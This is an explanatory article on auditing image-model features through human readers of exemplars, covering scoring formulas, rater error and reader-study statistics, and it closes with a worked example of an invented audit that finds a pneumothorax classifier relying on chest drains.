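Suppose a feature responds to a dog's nose, and 80% of the photograph has a below-average heatmap value, so *m* = 0.8. Someone who clicks just beside the nose, where the heatmap value is higher than in 95% of the image (*p* = 0.95), scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.875. Someone who clicks on the dog's back, where the value is higher than in 60% of the image (*p* = 0.6), scores 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. For a feature that responds to grass across half the photograph, *m* might be 0.5, and the same two values of *p* would score 0.95 and 0.6.

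Blind guesses do not always average 0.5 on this scale, although Colin and colleagues call it chance-anchored. By the formula, random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5 × *m*, which is 0.5 for the grass feature and 0.35 for the nose feature. People who are guessing also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and attending to the main object was enough to score 63% in the covered-image experiment described earlier. An auditor can measure the real baseline by having other people click on the same photographs after seeing uninformative exemplars.

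### Six models and 377 participants

Colin and colleagues compared six image models this way. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections and serve as a starting point for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each model. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three features that most influenced the model's classification. After quality checks, they analysed the answers of 377 online participants, whom they had not selected for expertise.

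| Model | Clicks (0–100) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood ViT-B's features better than those of any of the foundation models, which were all about the same size as ViT-B. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because ViT-S fell from second place to fourth when the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B stayed first, though every model lost 6 to 14 points. A click score therefore depends partly on the software used to locate the feature.

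Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features ranked last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Confidence varied little between models, so the reversal is small, but an auditor still can't use confidence in place of a test. People reading Kannada numerals made a similar mistake when they rated misleading examples as helpful.

The models whose features responded to small, compact regions had the highest scores, with a correlation of 0.91 between compactness and clicks. With only six models, other differences between them could explain this, but the link is plausible because a compact heatmap leaves fewer things in the picture to choose from. If the correlation also holds across features within a model, auditors could predict which features people are likely to misread. Many signs of disease, such as distorted tissue, are spread out, and features for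 those might be the hardest to read.

### Agreement, plausibility and correctness

The table scores descriptions for agreement and plausibility, neither of which measures whether a description is correct. To score agreement, Colin and colleagues compared the descriptions that different people had written for the same feature, using a language model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. To score plausibility, they used CLIP, which can compare text with images, to measure how well each description matched the highlighted parts of the nine exemplars. Descriptions paired with images from the wrong features averaged 0.19, and the highest scores were about 0.35.

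Readers can agree on a description that fits every exemplar and still be wrong about the feature. Suppose three radiologists all write "fine linear branching calcifications" for a feature that responds to any bright specks. They agree perfectly, and their description may fit all nine exemplars, but it is too narrow. Conversely, "white dots" and "calcium" might both predict the feature's response well but get a low score for agreement.

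Plausibility scores are also a problem in medicine because CLIP learned from general images and text. It may not associate "pleomorphic" with the right appearance, in which case a specialist's description could score lower than a lay reader's for that reason alone. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external model has its own biases and can't establish whether a description captures the feature. They used the same scorer for all six models to keep its biases constant. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't help when the two groups of readers use different vocabularies.

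To measure correctness, the auditor has to compare the name with the feature's response to images outside the exemplars.

### Scoring a name on all the images

Most crowdsourced studies have asked people whether a name fits the top-activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, scored names by how well they predict activations over the whole probe dataset. For each image *i*, let *a* be the feature's activation and let *c* be 1 if the image shows the thing in the name and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

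ρ = average over all images of (*aᵢ* − mean of *a*) × (*cᵢ* − mean of *c*) ÷ (*sₐ* × *s꜀*)

where *sₐ* and *s꜀* are the standard deviations of *a* and *c*. A perfect name scores 1 and an irrelevant one scores about 0.

The table applies this to the feature for bright specks, in a dataset of 10,000 mammogram patches. The feature responds about equally to all 500 patches with specks and not at all to the others. It responds just strongly enough to branching calcifications that they fill the top nine places.

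| Name | Patches that fit the name | Top nine that fit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine linear branching calcifications | 50, all with specks | 9 of 9 | 0.31 |
| Bright specks | 500 | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Bright structures | 2,500, including the 500 with specks | 9 of 9 | 0.40 |

All three names appear to fit the exemplars perfectly, but only the correlation penalises the first for being too narrow and the third for being too broad.

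Finding *c* is expensive because someone has to look at every image and decide whether it fits the name. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $600 for a single name, with 50,000 images and three online raters.

A random sample of images takes less work to check but is often useless. If one image in 1,000 fits the name, a random sample of 180 will contain none about five times out of six. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore favoured images that would contribute most to the correlation, mainly those with a strong activation that also fit the name. They didn't yet know which images fit, so they used estimates from SigLIP, which can match text to images like CLIP. They chose 80% of the sample this way and 20% at random, in case the estimates were wrong. They then weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an image that was ten times as likely to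 be chosen counts one tenth as much. This method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

Rater error is the other problem. Online raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in the study's validation test. If 100 of 10,000 images fit a name, one such rater would mark about 77 of those, along with some 2,277 that don't fit. A majority vote among three raters helps but ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead. In terms of odds, it is

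odds that the image fits = odds beforehand × (0.77 ÷ 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

Suppose that 5% of images fit the name. If two raters say yes and one says no, a majority vote counts the image as a fit, but the formula gives only a 15% probability that it fits. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. The researchers could also use SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. If that estimate is 50%, two yes votes out of three raise it to 77%. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

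Together the two methods made the study about 40 times cheaper, at $2,160 instead of about $90,000. It covered 1,000 neuron-name pairs, with 180 images and three raters for each. The savings depend on how careful the raters are. The first version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), had estimated a 13% error rate from five neurons with clear concepts, and a 150-fold saving.

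The names came from five automatic methods, the best of which averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. Methods that used large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that these methods focus on highly activating images and so produce names that are too specific. The best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. The study didn't test names written by people, but readers who see only the top exemplars have the same limited information.

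A low correlation doesn't always mean the namer did badly, because one short name may be unable to describe a neuron with several triggers. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores reflect both the quality of the explanation and how interpretable the feature is. This matters less when comparing specialists with lay readers who name the same features, because a difference between their scores can't come from the features alone.

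### When the raters don't know the subject

*Beyond Top Activations* warns in its supplement that raters without domain knowledge may favour simple descriptions over complex ones, and that comparing names in a specialised field may require expert raters. An auditor who hired online raters to compare "white specks" with "vascular calcifications" could easily conclude that the lay name was better. The raters would recognise white specks but mark calcified arteries almost at random, which would lower the correlation of the specialist's name even if that name were exactly right.

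Extra raters wouldn't solve this. The Bayesian formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, as people do when their attention wanders. If none of them can tell an artery from a duct, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula will give the wrong answer a higher probability with each vote.

Specialists should therefore decide which images fit each name, lay or clinical, without knowing who wrote it. This is slow but possible. If a radiologist needs five seconds per image, checking one name against 180 images takes 15 minutes, so checking one name for each of 60 features would take 15 hours.

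The savings from choosing images cleverly may be smaller in medicine, though. SigLIP's guesses reduced the typical error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts it recognised almost perfectly, but for concepts it barely recognised, the error was 27% with or without them. Choosing images by activation alone also worked much better than random sampling, and it doesn't require a model that can recognise medical concepts.

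### Naming a feature and then predicting it

In most of these tests, one person names a feature and another uses the name. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a small study of image features from a sparse autoencoder, had the same people do both. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with a number on every square for low, medium or high activation. They wrote down what the feature responded to, then predicted the numbers for ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random.

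The study used only two features, because even those took people 25 minutes on average. One responded to tree branches and the other to water, and most participants identified them correctly. But their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activations. People can evidently know that a feature responds to water without knowing how strongly it will respond to a particular patch of water. One participant wrote that the difference between the medium and high squares was impossible to see.

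Gemma, a language model working from written descriptions of the squares, reached 0.66 and 0.88. People and Gemma also tended to do well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues took the result as support for using a language model to score features automatically. That support is thin because it rests on two features, branches and water, that are easy to name. Relying on it for medical images would be risky.

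The researchers also excluded five of their 21 recruits, who gave either no explanation or a very vague one, such as "I don't know", for both features. That is sensible if the aim is to test a scoring method. An auditor who wants to know how well people read exemplars should keep such answers and count them as failures, especially if one group gives them more often than the other.

### Comparing specialists with lay readers

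For a fair comparison, experts and novices need to see the same exemplars and predict the unit's response to the same new images. These should include some images for which the names each group is likely to give the unit would lead to different predictions.

Swapping the names between groups can reveal where an advantage comes from. One set of specialists and lay readers names the features, and a second set predicts activations from the names alone, without seeing the exemplars. Half of the second set's names come from specialists and half from lay readers:

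| | Specialist predicts | Lay reader predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's name | A | B |
| Lay reader's name | C | D |

If specialists and lay readers both score high with specialists' names and low with lay readers' names, specialists write better names, and anyone can use them. An auditor could then hire specialists for the naming and cheaper readers for the testing. If only specialists using specialists' names score high, those names are good but useless to people who don't know the terms. If specialists score high with either set of names and lay readers score low with both, the specialists' advantage lies in recognising what the new images show, and lay readers' names may be good enough.

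### Why three specialists are too few

Suppose that three radiologists each answer 2,000 forced-choice questions, and that they score 80%, 85% and 90%. They average 85% over 6,000 answers. If the auditor treats every answer as an independent piece of evidence, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 6,000) ≈ 0.9 points.

That margin describes these three people. A hospital wants to know about radiologists in general, and the auditor has sampled only three of them. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and with three people, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The margin is therefore

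4.30 × 5 ÷ √3 ≈ 12.4 points,

so the true average for radiologists could be anywhere from about 73% to 97%.

Suppose that 40 lay readers average 78%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The radiologists average 7 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +17. Even with 6,000 answers from the radiologists, the auditor can't say whether radiologists are better than lay readers.

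Collecting more answers from the same three radiologists would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between them. Spreading the work over more radiologists helps a great deal. The next table keeps the total at 6,000 answers and assumes that radiologists differ as much as these three did.

| Specialists | Answers from each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | ±12.4 points |
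| 4 | 1,500 | ±8.0 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | ±5.3 points |
| 12 | 500 | ±3.3 points |

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades using multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several readers each interpret many cases and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study with 17 readers, cites advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers and cases.

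In an audit, the features take the place of the cases. If specialists and lay readers see the same features, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but the specialists' advantage may still vary from one feature to the next. It might be 25 points for calcifications and zero for chest muscle. The uncertainty in the average advantage is roughly

variance = *s*² ÷ *S* + *l*² ÷ *L* + *d*² ÷ *F*

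where *S*, *L* and *F* are the numbers of specialists, lay readers and features. The standard deviations *s* and *l* describe how much people in each group differ, and *d* describes how much the advantage differs between features.

With the numbers above, 200 features and a *d* of 12 points, the three terms are 8.3, 1.6 and 0.7. The specialists account for nearly 80% of the total, so the auditor should recruit more of them before adding lay readers or features. With only ten features, the last term would be 14.4, the largest of the three. With two, as in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, it would be 72, and adding readers could not make up for that.

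Colin and colleagues looked at the same trade-off in a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons and concluded that money was better spent on testing more features than on testing each feature more often. A random 60 of the 80 neurons gave nearly the same average as all 80, with a standard deviation of 0.006, but this understates the error for a larger population because any 60 of the neurons make up most of the full set. Judging by how much the averages of smaller samples varied, 60 neurons from a population of thousands would give a standard error of about 0.013, roughly twice as much.

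Their control experiment has a related weakness. The 95% interval for ResNet-50, from 58.1% to 62.0%, follows from treating all 2,480 answers as independent. But the answers came from 62 people who answered 40 questions each, and some people were probably better at answering by elimination, just as some features probably made it easier. The true interval is therefore likely to be wider. The ResNet-50 result would almost certainly still be distinguishable from 50%, but the 53.6% for ViT-B/32 might not be.

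Such an analysis doesn't require every specialist to read every feature. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a design in which all readers interpret all cases and a split-plot design that divides the work. Specialists and lay readers are different people, so comparing them resembles the comparison in *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI in Women*, where two separate groups of four readers interpreted the same cases. For right-or-wrong answers, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used a generalised linear mixed model. In an audit, such a model would estimate the odds of a correct answer from the reader's group, adjusting for each reader and feature. It should also let the specialists' advantage vary between features, because otherwise a large advantage on a few calcification features could be mistaken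 for a general one.

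## Planning and reporting an audit: a worked example

There appears to be no published standard for exemplar-based audits. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that the field has no standardized process for auditing its studies and call on it to develop one. The procedure described here is therefore a proposal, which combines the evidence on how people read exemplars with the rules medical researchers follow when reporting studies of human readers.

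The example is an invented audit of a classifier that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, though the problem the audit uncovers is real. The auditor has 40 features, three radiologists, twelve lay readers and 20 held-out images per feature.

### Chest drains in pneumothorax data

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains. It would then find patients whom doctors have already treated and miss those still in danger.

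*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist noticed this while reviewing a classifier's mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, whereas 80% of all those in the test set had one. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it, was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without drains.

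That gap doesn't prove that the classifier relied on drains, because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are also easier to see. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a classifier on X-rays in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had drains and 75% of the other cases did not. They then tested it only on X-rays that showed either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.23, so the classifier usually scored patients with only a drain higher than patients with only a collapsed lung. Undrained collapses being harder to see could hardly push the AUC so far below 0.5.

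Other studies found related effects. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a 13.2% drop in one system's sensitivity on X-rays without drains. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a classifier's performance differed significantly between men and women, but not after the researchers balanced the number of drains. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one model did better on X-rays with drains by the study's main measure.

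The effect isn't always large. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier built on the medical model MedCLIP had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. An auditor therefore has to measure it in the model being audited.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a hospital wants to use the classifier in its emergency department to flag untreated collapsed lungs. The audit has to support the claim that the pneumothorax score does not depend substantially on medical equipment or other marks that aren't signs of disease.

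Before anyone looks at an exemplar, the auditor writes down this claim and the result that would refute it. The claim fails if removing an equipment feature changes more than 5% of the classifier's decisions on X-rays that show the equipment. The auditor also chooses the measure in advance, because a different one can reverse the conclusion. In an imaginary audit that Lan and colleagues describe, a study of a heart-attack model passes every check until the auditors replace its measure of success. Under the new measure, several parts of the model that had seemed important have little effect or the opposite effect.

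The auditor picks the 30 features that most influence the pneumothorax score and 10 at random from the rest. The random 10 give only a rough idea of what the audit leaves out. Even if none of them responds to equipment, up to 26% of the unexamined features could still respond to it, at 95% confidence.

### Matching readers to claims

The right readers depend on what the auditor wants to conclude about a feature.

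| Claim | Whose reading counts | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to something easy to recognise, such as a tube or a printed letter | Lay readers, after a short lesson | Correct predictions on new images |
| The feature responds to a disease, or to one clinical finding but not a similar one | Specialists in that type of image | New images that show one finding without the other |
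| It is acceptable for the classifier to use the feature | Specialists who know how the hospital will use the classifier | Evidence that the feature's name is right |
| The classifier's answers depend on the feature | Neither group's | An intervention on the model |

Some evidence suggests that lay readers can recognise tubes. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people with no medical background labelled tubes in chest X-rays. Their labels agreed with those in a hospital dataset fairly well for chest drains (κ = 0.72), better for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck (κ = 0.91), and only moderately for feeding and breathing tubes. Software had extracted most of the hospital's labels from written reports, so some of the disagreements may be software errors.

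The two annotators had studied medical guidelines and tutorials first, and Cheplygina and colleagues caution that online workers might not take as much care. The twelve lay readers in the invented audit therefore get an hour's introduction to chest X-rays, with labelled pictures of common devices. It doesn't cover how to diagnose a collapsed lung, which may show only as a faint line near the edge of the chest.

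The second and third rows need specialists, even if a lay reader guesses the right word. A lay reader can report that a feature responds to tubes, but may not know that a chest drain means treatment has already begun.

### Naming the features independently

Each reader works alone and sees the features in a different random order, mixed with random and planted sets used to check for bias. The form has separate fields for what is visible, what it might mean medically, and a second possible explanation. Readers can also answer that they see no pattern. They don't learn how a feature affects the classifier until they have finished.

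All nine exemplars for feature 17 show both a collapsed lung and a chest drain. The three radiologists name the feature "pneumothorax", while the twelve lay readers write "tube" or something similar.

Both answers are understandable. The radiologists are used to looking for disease and expect to find a drain beside a treated collapsed lung. The lay readers can see the drain but not the collapse, so they have not ruled out the disease. They would probably have written "tube" even for a true pneumothorax feature with the same nine exemplars. The lay readers would win a vote twelve to three, but only because the auditor hired more of them.

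The exemplars can't settle the question either. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the probe dataset have drains, as in the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. If a feature responded only to collapsed lungs, and drains had no effect on the ranking, all nine exemplars would show drains with a probability of

0.8⁹ ≈ 13%.

If 80% of the X-rays with drains also show a collapsed lung, a feature that responded only to drains would produce nine such exemplars just as often, so the exemplars support the two names equally.

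### Predicting held-out responses

After naming a feature, each reader predicts which of its 20 held-out images activate it. An image counts as active if the feature's activation on it exceeds a cut-off the auditor chose beforehand. The number of active images varies from feature to feature so that readers can't work out the last few answers by counting.

Feature 17 is active on ten of the 20 held-out images. Eight of these show both a collapsed lung and a drain, and two show only a drain. The ten inactive images show neither. A radiologist who labels the feature "pneumothorax" predicts 18 of the 20 correctly, and a lay reader who labels it "tube" predicts all 20.

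A score of 90% is little reason to prefer the radiologists' name to the other one, because the held-out images come from the same hospital as the exemplars, where drains and collapsed lungs usually occur together.

### Comparing the two groups

Over all 40 features, suppose that the radiologists average 84% and the lay readers 79%. With the same spread between people and features as in the earlier calculation (5 points among radiologists, 8 among lay readers and 12 for the advantage from one feature to another), the variance of the difference is

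5² ÷ 3 + 8² ÷ 12 + 12² ÷ 40 = 8.3 + 5.3 + 3.6 = 17.3.

The 95% margin of error is about 10 points, allowing for the small number of radiologists. The 5-point lead could therefore be chance, and it isn't a good enough reason for the auditor to adopt the radiologists' names throughout.

Three radiologists may be enough for this audit because its claims are about a classifier, though they are too few to represent radiologists in general. Each name has to pass a test against the network's responses, whoever proposed it.

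For planning the next audit, it is more useful to split the results by type of feature, such as disease or equipment.

### Resolving the disagreement

The auditor looks for X-rays that fit one name for feature 17 but not the other, and works out what each explanation predicts. The auditor doesn't ask the fifteen readers to discuss the feature until they agree, because that might only show who is most persuasive.

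| What the feature might respond to | Drain only | Collapsed lung only |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | Inactive | Active |
| Drains | Active | Inactive |
| Either one | Active | Active |
| Only the two together | Inactive | Inactive |

The auditor can use an automatic drain detector to find candidates. The one in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), trained on the labels by Cheplygina and colleagues, was 97.1% accurate on held-out images from the same set. But all the X-rays in that set came from patients with pneumothorax, and a detector may do worse on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five X-rays without pneumothorax that a similar detector had labelled as having no drain, and three showed one.

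People therefore have to check the images. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes one common approach in reader studies, in which independent experts who are not among the readers set the correct answers. Two further radiologists, who don't know how the feature responded, confirm 20 X-rays with only a drain and 20 with only a collapsed lung. The two sets should match as far as possible in other ways, such as scanner, patient position and other equipment. Otherwise the feature might be responding to something else that patients with drains have in common.

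Feature 17 is active on 18 of the 20 X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung, and on 2 of the 20 that show a collapsed lung but no drain. The 95% intervals are roughly 70–97% and 3–30%, so the difference is clear even with so few images. The label "drain" correctly predicts 36 of the 40 responses and "pneumothorax" only 4, though "pneumothorax" had scored 90% on the ordinary held-out images.

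The four exceptions are worth checking again. Both radiologists may have overlooked a drain at the edge of the two collapsed-lung images that activated the feature. If so, the auditor reports the correction alongside the original count and rechecks the other 38 images just as carefully.

The lay readers' name may still be too broad, since "tube" also covers feeding and breathing tubes. The auditor therefore tests the feature on another 20 X-rays that show those tubes but no chest drain. Radiologists should choose the images because the non-medical annotators had more trouble with these types of tube. If the feature stays inactive on most of the images, "chest drain" is the better name.

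Sometimes the hospital has no images that separate two explanations. The auditor could then digitally erase the drain from some X-rays and see whether the activation falls, though erasing it may leave traces that affect the network. Otherwise the auditor should report both names and say that the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

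### Testing whether the classifier uses the feature

The auditor now knows what feature 17 responds to, but not whether it affects the classifier's decisions. To find out, the auditor removes the feature and reruns the classifier on 200 X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. As a control, the auditor also removes 20 other features with similar activity, one at a time, much as Zafeiriou and colleagues did with sets of features.

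Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a collapsed lung in 120 of the 200 X-rays, but in only 50 after feature 17 is removed. None of the other removals changes the count by more than ten. If feature 17 were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time, and its effect is also far larger than the rest. Removing it changes at least 35% of the decisions, well over the 5% limit, so the claim fails. The hospital shouldn't rely on this classifier to find untreated patients.

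If the removal had changed nothing, the classifier might still rely on drains, because other features may carry the same information. Lan and colleagues warn that networks can compensate for a missing part. The auditor should also compare the classifier's performance on collapsed lungs with and without drains, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. That comparison needs no exemplars, and an audit should include it regardless of how readers interpret the exemplars.

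A network with a drain feature may still have learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen adjusted their classifier's scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUC on the reverse combinations rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The scores must already have contained useful information about collapsed lungs. On the usual combinations, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, which suggests how much of the original performance came from drains. The adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

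### What specialist time costs

Suppose that naming a feature takes three minutes and each prediction takes five seconds. With ten extra sets to check for bias, each reader then needs about 3.6 hours. That is 11 hours in total for the three radiologists and 43 for the twelve lay readers. At assumed rates of $200 an hour for radiologists and $20 for lay readers, the radiologists cost about $2,200 and the lay readers about $870.

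Leaving out the radiologists to save money makes little sense for 40 features. They are the only readers who could have recognised a feature for a subtle disease, and their fees are small compared with the harm done by a classifier that misses untreated patients. The lay readers are also useful, because they noticed an object that the specialists took for granted. Fewer than twelve lay readers would probably be enough if the auditor doesn't need to compare the groups.

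The test that settled the interpretation of feature 17 took even less specialist time. If the two additional radiologists checked 80 candidates to find 40 suitable X-rays, they would need about 13 minutes in total. Spending time on such tests is better than hiring more people to look at the same nine exemplars.

In a large audit, lay readers or an AI model would have to name most of the features. Three radiologists together spend about 14 minutes per feature, so covering the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder would take about 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Specialists could instead concentrate on the features that most influence the classifier and on those with vague or conflicting names.

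Specialists should also check a random sample of the features on which the lay readers agreed. All twelve lay readers would probably have agreed on "tube" even if feature 17 had responded to collapsed lungs. If specialists check 60 such features and find no serious mistakes, the share of serious mistakes among all the features with lay agreement is probably below 5%.

Auditors can reduce the number of features further by first looking for groups of patients on which the classifier does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple program to group X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal activations. Chest drains appeared in 84% of the X-rays in a group with few errors, but in only 17% in a group with many. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have a good idea of what to look for in the exemplars.

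### What the report must state

Existing medical checklists cover much of what such a report needs. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) applies to studies that compare a test with the best available answer. In an audit, the reader's prediction serves as the test and the network's measured response as the answer. Under the guideline, researchers report whether they set their cut-offs in advance, what the readers knew, and how the researchers handled unclear results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI, including items on datasets and fairness.

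For agreement between readers, the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (Kottner, Audigé and colleagues, 2011) recommends reporting the readers' training and experience and whether they worked independently. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the annotators' instructions and how researchers resolved discrepancies. Published studies often omit such details. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 reader studies and found that 11 did not describe the readers' experience and 28 left it unclear whether the readers knew how common the disease was in the test images.

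These checklists were not designed for exemplars, so an audit report also has to explain how the auditor chose and displayed them. It should state:

1. the claim, the version of the model, its intended use and the result that would have refuted the claim, with the date on which the auditor fixed them;
2. how the auditor chose the features, and how many nobody examined;
3. the probe dataset, the ranking method and exactly what the readers saw;
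4. the number of readers in each group, their medical and technical experience, their instructions and any ties to the developer;
5. every original name, including answers of "no pattern", and the results of the bias checks;
6. each group's predictions set against the network's responses, with the cut-off and a margin of error that allows for differences between readers and between features;
7. every disagreement, the images that the auditor used to test it, who labelled them and what happened;
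8. which features the auditor removed or altered and what changed, and for all other features, that their effect on the model's answers is unknown.
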